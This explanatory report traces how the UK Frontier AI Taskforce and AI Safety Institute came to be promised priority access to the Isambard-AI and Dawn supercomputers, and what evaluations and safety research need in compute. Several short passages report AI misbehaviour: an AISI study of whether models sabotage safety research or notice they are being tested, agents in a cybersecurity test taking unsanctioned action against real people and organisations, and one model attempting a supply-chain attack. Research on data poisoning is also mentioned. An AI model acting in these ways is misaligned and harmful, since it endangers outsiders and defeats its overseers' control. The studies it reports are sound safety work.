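# Public compute for the UK Frontier AI Taskforce: Isambard-AI, Dawn and the AI Research Resource

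## How did the Taskforce and the AI Research Resource come to be linked?

The Frontier AI Taskforce was a team of researchers and civil servants that the British government assembled in 2023 to study the risks of the most advanced AI models. Ministers gave it an initial £100 million and appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor and founder of the start-up Songkick, as its chair. It started in April as the Foundation Model Taskforce, was renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce on 7 September, and became the AI Safety Institute (AISI) in November. AISI was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

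The AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a public computing service for AI research. At first it consisted of two supercomputers, Isambard-AI at the University of Bristol and Dawn at the University of Cambridge. On 1 November 2023 the government promised the Taskforce priority access to both. The AIRR and the Taskforce had separate origins. An expert panel had proposed the AIRR, for universities and companies, before the Taskforce had funding or a chair.

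### Compute, GPUs and supercomputers

In AI, "compute" means processing power. A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers called weights. Training repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the model's output, and running the model combines them with what the user types. Both require enormous numbers of multiplications and additions.

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, does thousands of simple calculations at once, while an ordinary computer's central processor handles a wide variety of tasks but does relatively few calculations at a time. Engineers designed the GPU to draw images on screens, and it turned out to suit AI very well. An AI supercomputer connects hundreds or thousands of GPUs through a fast network so they can share a job too big for any one of them. Operators ration time on these machines in GPU-hours, so running 100 GPUs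 for ten hours uses 1,000 GPU-hours.

Engineers measure a supercomputer's speed in operations per second. A petaflop machine performs a thousand trillion operations each second, and an exascale machine at least a thousand times more. The UK government's *Technology Secretary announces investment boost* (November 2023) gave Isambard-AI's planned speed as over 200 petaflops, compared with trillions of calculations per second for a new smartphone. A person making one decision every second would need 6.3 billion years to match one second of Isambard-AI's work.

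Demand for computing power had grown rapidly by 2023, though estimates varied. Hogarth told a House of Lords committee that the compute available to a given model had risen by a factor of 100 million in a decade, while the government's expert reviewers put the increase for the largest models at a factor of 10 billion. Private companies supplied nearly all of this compute. Governments that want to give others access can buy machines or provide vouchers for commercial cloud services, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, counts both as "public compute". The AIRR takes the first approach.

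### The plan for an AI Research Resource

The UK government's *Independent Review of The Future of Compute*, which a panel of five published on 6 March 2023, proposed the AIRR. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor and a vice president of research at Google, chaired the panel. It found that the UK had 1.3% of the world's supercomputing capacity in November 2022 and no machine among the fastest 25. The best British system, ARCHER2, ranked 28th and ran on conventional processors.

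The shortage was worse for AI. British researchers had access to fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, while a single European machine, Leonardo, had 14,000 and the American Perlmutter had 6,000. Meta had used 21,400 in 2022. The directors of British public facilities reported that most of their systems were full or oversubscribed. In one case from the review, researchers from Imperial College London and the AI company DeepMind wanted to train a neural network in 2020 to solve a central equation of quantum chemistry. They needed 850,000 GPU-hours and got them in Germany, because no public machine in Britain could do the job. It would have taken all of the British A100s more than five weeks, running nonstop.

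The panel asked for at least 3,000 top-specification accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) and wanted the new resource established by summer 2023. It based the figure on existing supply, competitor countries' spending, and the size of recent training runs by publicly supported teams. French researchers, for instance, had trained the language model BLOOM on 384 A100 GPUs over four months. With 3,000 A100s, the same number of GPU-hours would take about 16 days. The request was still modest by industry standards. The panel noted a suggestion from the AI company Anthropic that the American public sector would need about 100,000 GPUs to compete with private laboratories. Because large machines take time to procure, the panel also suggested renting commercial cloud capacity in the meantime.

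The recommendation named "academic and commercial users" and did not mention a government team that would test models. The panel treated safety mainly as a matter of supervising users. It thought ministers might consider ethics and safety oversight for compute-intensive research, and might fund work on ways to monitor how people use large machines. Two British think tanks thought this was inadequate. GovAI's *Response to the UK's Future of Compute Review* criticised the lack of adequate strategies for responsible use. Both GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposed tiered access to the AIRR, under which anyone wanting a larger allocation would have to demonstrate responsible use or accept outside scrutiny. They were concerned with what people might build on public machines, whereas the later link to the Taskforce rested on the idea that the government would use the machines to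 examine what companies had built.

The government soon promised money for two of the panel's recommendations, an exascale supercomputer and the AIRR. In the Spring Budget of 15 March the chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, committed around £900 million to them "because AI needs computing horsepower", according to Computing's *UK pledges £900 million towards exascale supercomputer*. A week later the science minister, George Freeman (2023), said in *ICT*, a written parliamentary answer, that the investment was subject to approval of a business case and that spending would begin that year. *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*, a later announcement by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that funds most British research, gives the AIRR's portion as £100 million. That left most of the £900 million for the exascale machine.

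### A taskforce with a separate £100 million

Ministers first mentioned the Taskforce in the same month, in the Integrated Review Refresh, an update of their foreign and security policy. They funded it on 24 April with another £100 million. The UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* explains that this money came on top of the Budget's £900 million. The AIRR's £100 million was part of that £900 million.

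Safety was only part of the Taskforce's original brief. Ministers modelled it on the body that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. They wanted it to build "sovereign" capability in foundation models, the general-purpose systems that include language models, and to start pilots in public services within six months. Its first link to public compute came when ministers gave it a "crucial role" in ensuring that the compute money already announced in the Budget strengthened the country's capability in foundation models. The April announcement did not give it privileged access to the machines.

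The Taskforce's emphasis shifted in June. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers named safety research as a key focus for the months before an international AI safety summit that Britain would host that autumn. AI companies had also agreed to give the Taskforce early or priority access to their models. To do technical research on those models, it would need its own computers or access to someone else's.

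The new name in September reflected the same shift. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day, and a ministerial statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023) linked the change to the team's role in evaluation. Five days after the renaming, Hogarth told the Lords' Communications and Digital Committee that the core objective was "state capacity", meaning enough expertise inside government that the public need not rely on companies "marking their own homework" (*Large language models*, 2023). Hogarth said the £100 million was primarily for recruiting expert researchers, of whom the Taskforce then had ten. Baroness Harding, a committee member, observed that £100 million buys quite a lot of AI researchers, but Hogarth did not list a supercomputer among the uses of the money.

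### What the Taskforce did about compute

People outside the Taskforce seem to have done the buying. On 20 August 2023 the *Telegraph* reported that officials were in talks with the chipmakers Nvidia, AMD and Intel about equipment for the AIRR. *UK to spend GBP100 million on artificial intelligence chips*, Rosenvinge's summary of that story for the news agency Alliance News, described a UKRI-led effort that was close to ordering up to 5,000 Nvidia GPUs. The law firm Akin Gump's *Report on UK Spending on AI Research and Resources* (2023) summarised a *Guardian* report of the same day, which added that some officials thought the budget far too low to keep pace with the United States, the European Union and China. A government spokesperson replied with a general commitment to supporting British compute. These second-hand accounts of newspaper stories would deserve little weight on their own,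 but by November the government was giving Isambard-AI's size as 5,000 Nvidia chips, which supports them.

Meanwhile the Taskforce needed computing from elsewhere, because neither of the AIRR's machines was running yet. In its first progress report, on 7 September, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) set itself the goal of giving government researchers the same resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. It was working with No 10 Data Science, the data team in the prime minister's office, to arrange computing infrastructure for interpretability research, which studies a model's internal workings, and for fine-tuning, in which researchers train an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. Hogarth, who wrote the report, did not give the number of chips or name a supplier, so the scale of this arrangement is unclear.

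On 13 September, the day after Hogarth's appearance in the Lords, ministers named Bristol as the home of the AIRR and announced Isambard-AI, a cluster of "thousands" of GPUs. In the UK government's *Bristol set to host UK’s most powerful supercomputer to turbocharge AI innovation*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, presented the machine as a resource for researchers and industry, "including through the mission-critical work of our Frontier AI Taskforce". By then the panel's target of summer 2023 had almost passed, and the government did not yet have the supercomputer.

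In the second progress report of 30 October (Frontier AI Taskforce, 2023), Hogarth said the Taskforce had "supported" the University of Bristol and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) in setting up Isambard-AI. He presented this as a response to the "compute divide" between industry and public researchers, but did not explain what the support consisted of.

The Taskforce's influence on the project is hard to establish, partly because the Taskforce was itself part of DSIT. The department's ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the department's most senior civil servant was responsible for its spending. Taskforce researchers could easily have advised colleagues on what to buy, or pressed them to buy more, without leaving much public record. But the panel's recommendation and the Budget money both came before Hogarth's appointment, and according to press reports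 in August, UKRI was in charge of the purchase. UKRI named the government, itself, the two universities, Intel and Dell as partners in the AIRR, and in the same announcement it described the Taskforce as a user. The Taskforce most likely gave useful help to a project that was already under way and would probably have gone ahead without it.

The second report also describes the effect of the new investments as if it had already happened. Hogarth wrote that they "fundamentally change the kind of projects researchers can take on inside the Taskforce", a few lines after describing how powerful Isambard-AI would be "when built".

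### Bletchley Park and the end of the Taskforce

The formal link came two days later, on 1 November, the opening day of the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Donelan raised the AIRR's budget from £100 million to £300 million, of which £225 million would go to Isambard-AI. Donelan also added Dawn, a Cambridge machine with over 1,000 Intel chips that was due to start within two months. The two machines would have around 6,000 GPUs, twice the panel's minimum, and more than 30 times the capacity of the country's largest existing public facilities for AI.

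In this announcement the UK government promised the Taskforce priority access. Ministers also changed how they described the AIRR. In March the case for it had been that British science and industry were falling behind. At Bletchley ministers put the Taskforce first among its beneficiaries and the safety of advanced models first among its purposes, ahead of drug discovery and clean energy. The setting must explain some of this, since the summit was about AI safety. The AIRR was still a general research facility, and UKRI described it on the same occasion as a service for public researchers, academia and industry.

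The Taskforce ended before it could use the compute it had been promised. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced on 26 October that a permanent institute would continue its work, and in November the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) set out the terms. Hogarth stayed on as chair and the research team became the core of AISI. The Taskforce's other duties, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening the UK's AI capabilities, remained with the department. The Taskforce's April role of steering the compute budget had been part of its work on capabilities, so AISI seems to have inherited the promised access to the machines but not the say over the investment.

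Priority access to the AIRR passed to AISI along with the staff. At that point Isambard-AI had no GPUs in place. *Isambard-AI* (2024) projected that the first phase would come online in May or June 2024 and that the full machine, with 5,448 GPUs, would be in production by the end of that year.

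## Why did the government say that testing AI models needed public supercomputers?

Ministers and the Taskforce gave their reasons for linking model testing to the AIRR between September and November 2023, in two progress reports, a speech by the prime minister, two press releases and a policy paper. None of them includes an estimate of how many GPU-hours a model test would take. The case consists of four claims spread across these sources, and its strength depends a good deal on what "testing" means.

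### The official case

In September, the Frontier AI Taskforce began by seeking to give its researchers the same resources they would find at Anthropic, DeepMind or OpenAI. Hogarth said the companies' promise of "deep model access" meant that researchers would not be constrained in evaluating models. He said computing infrastructure was for fine-tuning, interpretability research "and more". On this account, evaluating a model mainly required access to it.

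By the end of October the emphasis had changed. Hogarth wrote in the Frontier AI Taskforce's second report that model access was "only one part of the picture" because of the compute divide between industry and public researchers. Hogarth thought good infrastructure was "pivotal" to building AI safety expertise within the state. Hogarth gave one example, "large-scale interpretability experiments", and did not mention routine evaluation.

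In November, on the first day of the Bletchley summit, the UK government justified the Taskforce's priority access by pointing to bioweapons and cyberattacks. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology then made a broader claim in AISI's founding paper, published the same month, that "running evaluations and advancing safety research will also depend on access to compute". It then promised priority access without explaining why an evaluation would need a supercomputer.

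The fourth claim was about independence. Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, said that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it, which were also competing to build the best models fastest. The department added that nobody outside the companies could verify their results, and that only governments could run tests related to national security, because these require very sensitive knowledge. This is a good argument for having testers outside the companies, but it doesn't settle whose computers they should use. Sunak did not connect independent testing with public computers. He introduced AISI in a passage about keeping people safe, and discussed the government's supercomputer spending much later, in a passage about economic opportunity, as a reason for entrepreneurs to choose Britain.

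### Questioning a company's model over the internet

Most evaluations of commercial models start with a tester writing a task, such as finding a weakness in a practice computer network. The tester's software sends the task to the company through an API, an online interface that lets one program use another. The company's GPUs run the model and return its answer as text. If the model is working as an agent, using software tools to complete a task in many steps, the answer may contain a command. The tester's software runs that command in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and sends the result back to the model. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times before a person or another AI model scores the record of the exchange.

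The company that developed the model under test keeps the weights, so a public GPU cannot run it. That company, or a cloud firm it pays, does nearly all the work that requires GPUs. Sandboxes and record-keeping run well on ordinary processors, so a public GPU adds little.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether four models would sabotage safety research if an AI company used them as research assistants. Three of the models came from Anthropic, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and the fourth was OpenAI's GPT-5. A separate copy of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran the tests, playing the human user and making up the tools' results. To make the setting realistic, the researchers reverse-engineered Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and compared their simulations with logs of AISI staff using it.

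The difficulties Souly and colleagues reported in running the models were about access. They could read the full chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before answering, for Anthropic's models but not for GPT-5. GPT-5 never mentioned that it might be in a test, but without its full reasoning the researchers had less basis for judging whether it had noticed. In one comparison they had to use the released version of Opus 4.5 because the preview was unavailable. They do not mention government GPUs, and more GPUs would not have solved either problem.

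Public machines could still help a little. AISI could use them to run a freely available model that plays the user or grades the results, which would make it less reliant on one company's model to examine that company's other models. Quality might drop somewhat, since the researchers had picked Sonnet 4.5 after it did the job best in early trials.

### What an evaluation costs in compute

In one sense, the department was right that evaluations depend on compute, and they depend on it more now than in 2023. Testers measure a model's use of computing in tokens, the short pieces of text that it reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports tests that varied the number of tokens agents could use on each task. About 8% of the narrow cybersecurity tasks required at least 10 million tokens. One simulated attack on a network would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and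 no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

A tester who stops too early will therefore underestimate what a model can do. AISI estimated that, with 2.5 million tokens per task, the best models could reliably handle cybersecurity tasks that take a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million, the estimate rose to 14 hours. AISI's earlier work with the security company Irregular found that, from around November 2025, new models became able to make productive use of 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets.

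Testers repeat each task to average out chance variation, which multiplies the computing needed. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduced a tool, optstop, that reduces this repetition. Evaluators normally decide in advance how many times to run every task, although some results settle after a few runs. Optstop tracks the range in which a model's true performance probably lies, and stops sampling once the range is narrow enough or has stopped changing. If neither happens, the evaluation runs to its planned end. The tool also requires more data when a model's estimated success rate is below 1%, because a single success at a dangerous task may be what the tester is looking for.

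Pilditch tested the method in *Knowing When to Stop* on a typical design of 200 questions with ten repetitions each, or 2,000 runs. It cut the number of runs by 57% to 97%, sometimes to as few as 60, and reached equivalent overall conclusions. The tests used public benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics and writing. AISI acknowledged that the method might save less in evaluations with fewer planned runs, though saving even a few matters when each run is long and expensive. Some evaluations of frontier models now use hundreds of millions of tokens.

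Public GPUs, such as those in the Bristol supercomputer, can meet these costs only if the government has the model's weights. Otherwise, the tester must buy tokens from the company that owns the model or persuade the company to provide them.

### Running a model on public machines

The government can run a model itself only if it has a copy of the weights, which engineers load into GPU memory. A model with 100 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes. That was more than a single GPU could hold in 2023, so engineers had to split the model across several GPUs, which exchanged results as they calculated.

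Researchers who run a model themselves can examine its internal calculations. A language model processes text through a series of layers, each of which turns one long list of numbers into another. A company's API normally returns only the final text, but someone running the model can record the numbers at every layer. Interpretability researchers look for patterns in these numbers, such as a signal that tends to accompany false statements. They can then alter the signal partway through a calculation and check whether the answer changes. One such experiment takes little computing power, but repeating it across many layers and many thousands of texts takes a lot, and this is presumably what Hogarth meant by "large-scale".

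Holding the weights also helps with ordinary evaluations. The model stays the same, so another team can repeat a test exactly, and no company can withdraw the model halfway through. The company also does not see the questions, which matters if they draw on classified knowledge of weapons or hacking methods. This is the clearest link between the department's national security argument and public hardware.

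But however many GPUs it had, the government could not study the internal workings of a commercial model without the model's weights. Companies had promised the Taskforce early and "deeper" access to their models, but neither progress report mentions that they would hand over weights.

That leaves open-weight models, which their developers publish for anyone to download. They are worth testing in their own right because a developer cannot recall a model once people have copies. In 2026, AISI tested two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and found that they performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Findings about an open-weight model may apply to its closed competitors, but researchers cannot confirm this without access to those as well.

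Some of the people who advised the government on compute recognised that access to existing models could partly make up for a lack of machines. GovAI valued a national computing resource partly because it would let academics scrutinise frontier models, but also recommended giving them access to large models that companies had already trained. *Future of compute review*, a submission of evidence to the government's review, suggested doing this through APIs. API access is much cheaper than a supercomputer for someone who only wants to send prompts to a model. It would not have been enough for the interpretability researchers in Hogarth's example, who need more than the text that an ordinary API returns.

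### Training models for experiments

Public GPUs are most useful when researchers want to train models themselves. Training a model usually takes far more memory than running it. Each time the GPUs adjust the weights, they must first calculate how much every weight contributed to the error in the model's prediction, which requires storing several extra numbers per weight.

A safety experiment may require several training runs. To test whether removing dangerous biology from the training data makes a model safer, researchers might compare a model trained on the full data with one trained on the filtered data. To find out whether the protection lasts, they fine-tune the filtered model on the missing material and test it again. They have to repeat the process for each model size or filter strictness they want to study. Some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an API, but customers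 cannot change its original training data.

AISI has done research of this type. In October 2026 it reported that filtering the training data of open-weight protein models was an effective safeguard but might not survive fine-tuning. A year earlier, it had worked with Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in a model's training data. They concluded that such attacks may be easier than researchers had believed. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had anticipated similar work in 2023. Its list of possible projects included secure ways to fine-tune models with sensitive data and studies of training on AI-generated text.

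The goal of matching the companies' resources was unrealistic. The whole AIRR was to have less than a third as many GPUs as Meta had used in 2022, though they would be newer, and AISI would share them with other British researchers. AISI could train small and medium-sized models and look for general lessons, but it could not reproduce the training of a frontier model, and some behaviour may appear only at that scale.

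The official case for public compute is therefore much stronger for safety research than for testing companies' models. The Taskforce's progress reports mostly kept the two separate, but the November documents grouped evaluations and research together.

### Model access, staff and security

Critics could still doubt that GPUs were the main constraint. AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, so it relies on goodwill. In September 2026, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until American agencies had reviewed them, according to press reports. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, linked the request to Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and noted that it was the second time in a month that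 Anthropic had not submitted a model. The administration reversed its decision in October, according to a *Telegraph* report summarised in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The interruption lasted 17 days by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count, and owning a supercomputer would not have shortened it.

Supporters of public compute can reply that a country that depends on foreign companies for models should avoid depending on them for computers too. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026) estimates that Britain hosts around 4% of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1%. Foreign cloud providers manage most of the rest, and the researchers warned that those companies or their governments could make servers in Britain unusable. A publicly controlled machine would let AISI keep working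 on open-weight models during such a dispute. It would not restore access to closed models, which the researchers treated as a separate vulnerability.

Staffing was another constraint. In the Frontier AI Taskforce's second progress report, Hogarth described persuading leading researchers to join the government as the Taskforce's hardest challenge and said it could not compete on pay. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, Julian David, the head of the trade association techUK, called it vital that AISI have both the compute and the skills it would need.

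Compute and recruitment are partly linked, however. Hogarth thought that researchers joined the companies partly for the chance to learn, and few of them would want a job where they could not run experiments. People who have trained models and studied their internals are probably also better judges of what companies tell them. This may be the best reason to give evaluators more GPUs than their evaluations strictly require. It is hard to say how many more it justifies, since a researcher can learn a great deal on a few dozen.

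Security is a different problem because more compute can make it worse. During a routine cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, AI agents under test at AISI took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. AISI later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack (tampering with software that others rely on). In October it described changes to its test environment and the work that remained. More GPUs would have let AISI run more agents, but it first needed better ways to contain them.

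The same concern complicates the argument about sensitive tests. To keep classified questions off a company's servers, the government needs a secure computer that it controls, but not necessarily a large one. Isambard-AI and Dawn are university machines built for many outside users. AISI would have to show that it could keep other users out before it used them for its most sensitive work or asked a company to put its model weights on them.

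## What was built in Bristol and Cambridge, and when could it be used?

Isambard-AI entered full service in July 2025, about a year later than ministers had promised at Bletchley. Dawn, the smaller Cambridge machine, was running by the end of 2023, but in mid-2024 only a limited group of early users could use it. AISI had priority access to the AI Research Resource, but the resource was largely unfinished for most of AISI's first 20 months.

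### How Bristol got the machine

At the start of July 2023, officials asked the operators of British supercomputers whether any could find space, power and support staff for a large AI system within 12 months. The University of Bristol was already buying Isambard 3, a conventional supercomputer, and had found a site for it in a car park at the National Composites Centre, on a science park at the edge of the city. The site could supply up to 5 megawatts of power. Planning permission there took about eight weeks, compared with at least six months in the city centre.

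According to the Bristol team's paper, *Isambard-AI*, the university bid in mid-July for a machine with 3,000 GPUs, the minimum that the government's expert panel had recommended. DSIT held its first call with the team on 18 August. After a few weeks of discussion, the department asked for the largest system that could run on 5 megawatts. The final design had 5,448 GPUs, over 80% more than the bid.

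Simon McIntosh-Smith, who leads the Bristol team, and his colleagues attribute the larger size to a request from the government, without naming the people or team behind it. Hogarth did not say what the Taskforce's support involved, but if it made a difference to the project, it may well have been to the size.

Ministers announced the award on 13 September, and the university asked suppliers for proposals the same day. It approached only companies on an existing list of approved suppliers, so it did not have to run a full public tender. The companies had two weeks to propose a supercomputer, a building to house it and five years of support. Only Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), which was already supplying Isambard 3, responded. The university's contract notice, also titled *Isambard-AI*, dates the contract award to 18 October and gives its value as £175,875,000 before VAT. It lists the machine's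 purposes as providing the AIRR and supporting the Taskforce.

The university received only one bid, so it could not compare prices. A longer competition might have attracted another bidder, but ministers wanted a working machine by the following summer, and HPE already had a project on the site.

### Why the design suits AI

Isambard-AI has 1,362 nodes, each a computer with four GPUs. Nvidia combines each GPU with an ordinary processor in a single package, which it calls a superchip, and data can pass between the two at about 900 gigabytes per second. The four GPUs in a node have 384 gigabytes of fast memory in total, enough to run a model with 100 billion weights, which would not fit on a single GPU.

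Training a large model requires many nodes. Typically, each group of GPUs works through a different batch of text, and the groups then combine their corrections to the weights before starting the next batch. A slow network would leave the GPUs idle, so each one has its own 200-gigabit connection. Training also pauses regularly to save a copy of the model in case a part fails. To keep these pauses short, the team specified flash storage that could write almost 2,000 gigabytes per second.

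Space and heat were the main physical constraints. The team had about 550 square metres for more than 5,000 GPUs, each of which might draw over 600 watts. HPE's cabinets hold 440 GPUs each. Liquid removes the heat by flowing through metal plates that touch the chips, a method that cuts the power needed for cooling by up to 90%, according to insideHPC's *£225M HPE-NVIDIA ‘Isambard-AI’ Supercomputer Launched in UK* (2025).

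The building is a modular data centre, which arrives in prefabricated sections. Trucks delivered the phase 1 data centre, which houses 168 GPUs, on 11 March 2024. Workers assembled it in 24 hours, and all the GPUs had passed their tests by 26 March.

Several features would help AISI keep its work separate from that of the machine's other users. The network hardware labels each packet of data with its group and blocks traffic between groups, and users cannot see or change the labels. In April 2024, however, the management software offered only what *Isambard-AI* calls "soft" separation, which the team planned to strengthen. That was probably adequate for ordinary research but not for protecting a company's most valuable model weights.

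### What the headline speeds mean

The two speeds usually given for Isambard-AI are over 21 exaFLOP/s (21,000 petaFLOP/s) on 8-bit numbers and about 250 petaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, a difference of more than 80 times. A 64-bit number has about 16 significant figures, while an 8-bit one has only one or two. Weather forecasts and other physical simulations usually need the longer format because rounding errors build up over millions of steps. Neural networks tolerate much rougher arithmetic, which a GPU can do far faster. "Exascale" normally means at least one exaFLOP/s on 64-bit numbers, and Isambard-AI reaches about a quarter of that speed.

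In November 2023, the University of Bristol promised in *Unprecedented £225m investment to create UK's most powerful supercomputer in Bristol* a machine ten times as powerful as the country's fastest, with a speed of 200 petaFLOP/s. The comparison is with ARCHER2's 64-bit speed, which was 20 petaFLOP/s according to Data Center Dynamics' *Breaking Dawn*.

The UK government claimed a 30-fold increase in AI computing capacity from Isambard-AI and Dawn together, compared with the largest public AI facilities. The Bristol team claimed about the same increase from Isambard-AI alone, compared with everything previously available in the country.

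The expert panel counted fewer than 1,000 Nvidia A100 GPUs, and Isambard-AI has over five times as many GPUs. On 16-bit numbers, a common format for training, each is about three times as fast as an A100, so the total increase is roughly 17-fold. The claimed 30-fold increase depends on using the new GPUs' 8-bit speed, which has no direct equivalent on an A100. The claim is defensible, but many researchers would have seen a smaller gain.

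### How long a training run would take

Real training is much slower than the peak figures. Nvidia's 8-bit figure of about 4 petaFLOP/s per GPU applies only when the chip can skip half the multiplications because they involve zeros, which is rarely possible in training. Without that shortcut, and with 16-bit numbers, the peak is about 1 petaFLOP/s. GPUs also spend time waiting for data and for each other, so a well-run job might achieve 40% of the lower peak, or 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per GPU.

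Engineers estimate that training a language model takes six floating-point operations (FLOP) per weight for every token of text. Two of these go into predicting the next token, and four into calculating how the weight should change. A model with 13 billion weights trained on 260 billion tokens therefore needs 6 × 13 billion × 260 billion, or about 2 × 10²² FLOP. At the assumed speed, that takes about 14,000 GPU-hours.

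The research group Epoch AI has estimated that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times as much computation, to train GPT-4, a frontier model it released in March 2023.

| Training run | FLOP | GPU-hours | Phase 1 (168 GPUs) | Full machine (5,448 GPUs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13-billion-weight model | 2 × 10²² | 14,000 | 84 hours | Under 3 hours |
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 14 million | Over 9 years | About 3.5 months |

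These times assume that one project has the whole machine and that adding GPUs never reduces their efficiency, so real runs would take longer. TechInformed's *Isambard supercomputer drives real world use case* quotes a more optimistic estimate of "a few weeks" for a latest-generation model. Isambard-AI would need about five times the useful speed assumed here to train a model on GPT-4's scale in three weeks.

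The gap is wider for the models of 2026. The columnist Parmy Olson (2026) notes in *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* that Anthropic has access to more than 220,000 Nvidia chips through its agreement to use one data centre in Tennessee. A three-month training run on all of them would take about ten years on Isambard-AI, even if those chips were no faster than Isambard-AI's own.

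Isambard-AI suits smaller safety experiments much better. Training the 13-billion-parameter model ten times to compare ways of filtering its data would take five weeks on phase 1 but about 26 hours on the full machine.

### Dawn's Intel chips

Dawn has 1,024 Intel GPUs in 256 Dell servers, and each GPU has 128 gigabytes of memory, according to University of Cambridge's *Dawn*. TOP500's *Dawn*, an entry in the twice-yearly ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists its measured 64-bit speed as 19.46 petaFLOP/s, about the same as ARCHER2's. In 2024, Data Center Dynamics questioned whether Dawn was the country's fastest AI supercomputer, as billed, partly because Intel did not appear to have published its speed on the shorter numbers that AI uses.

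Paul Calleja, who runs research computing at Cambridge, wanted to reduce the UK's dependence on Nvidia. He argued that a government spending hundreds of millions of pounds on hardware should put two-thirds into the market leader and a third into building up alternatives. Cost may also have been a factor, since Intel and Dell offered to fund the first phase in full.

The main drawback is that many AI programs rely on CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and need adapting before they will run on Intel chips. Calleja expected Intel's oneAPI, which works across different makes of chip, to win in the end, but acknowledged that Nvidia had a ten-year head start. Adapting code might be worthwhile for a scientific project that will last decades, but it is harder to justify for a small team like AISI's that has to keep up with new models.

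### Promised dates and actual dates

The government's Bletchley announcement, as quoted by Silicon UK, said both machines would be running "from summer 2024". University of Bristol's *Isambard AI Project Description*, a schedule to the grant letter, allowed more time. It calls summer 2024 a "shared ambition" but gives 31 March 2024 as the expected date for phase 1 and 30 September for phase 2. Research was to begin in December, after final acceptance of the machine. The schedule also warns that factors outside the university's control might slow the installation.

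Phase 1 was roughly on time. Its GPUs passed their tests five days before the end of March, and the team expected the first users in May or June. Phase 2, which contained 97% of the GPUs, came much later. Work on its foundations had only recently begun in April 2024, and it was still under construction that July, according to a parliamentary answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, formally launched the full machine on 17 July 2025 (UK government, *Engines of AI primed to accelerate new breakthroughs, economic growth*), more than nine months after the date in the grant letter. Some researchers got access earlier. According to DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), published the same day as the launch, many of the AIRR's chips had been in use for the previous six months under an early access scheme.

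Accounts differ on when Dawn could be used. In insideHPC's *Dell and Intel Deploy UK AI Supercomputer at Univ. of Cambridge* (2023), Calleja called its first phase "deployed and ready to use now". But Narayan told Parliament that Dawn was not yet publicly operational in July 2024, when early users had access to only about 400 of its chips. Both can be true, because a university can run jobs for a few partners long before it can support a national service.

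Twenty-one months from contract to launch was fast for public infrastructure. *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that London Economics, a consultancy that evaluated the AIRR for the government, called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable". But AISI had to keep pace with companies that released new models every few months, and a one-year delay meant it missed several rounds of releases.

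### What it cost

The government announced £225 million for Isambard-AI, while the Bristol team put the investment at over £300 million, probably because the two figures cover different things. With VAT at 20%, HPE's contract comes to about £211 million, which fits the team's figure of over £200 million for the hardware, building, power supply and cooling. An allowance for preparing the site could account for most of the remaining £14 million of the government's £225 million.

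The higher figure includes running costs, mainly electricity and then staff, over five to six years. Running at 5 megawatts for five years would use about 219 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost about £55 million at an assumed 25 pence each. With salaries added, a total above £300 million is plausible. The government's 2023 budget for the whole AIRR was also £300 million, but this is a coincidence. Salmon gives the investment in the AIRR's first stage as £250 million, which would leave £25 million for Dawn.

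### Cuts in 2024 and a bigger plan in 2025

In August 2024, a month after winning the general election, Labour shelved £1.3 billion of planned computing projects. It withdrew £800 million for an exascale machine in Edinburgh and £500 million for expanding the AIRR, arguing that the Conservatives had promised the money without budgeting for it. The two parties continued to dispute whether the Edinburgh funding had ever existed.

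Work on Isambard-AI continued after Labour withdrew £500 million from the AIRR. Cambridge probably lost more than Bristol, because Calleja had hoped to install a second phase of Dawn in 2024 with ten times the performance. Data Center Dynamics had reported that the government promised the same amount for this upgrade.

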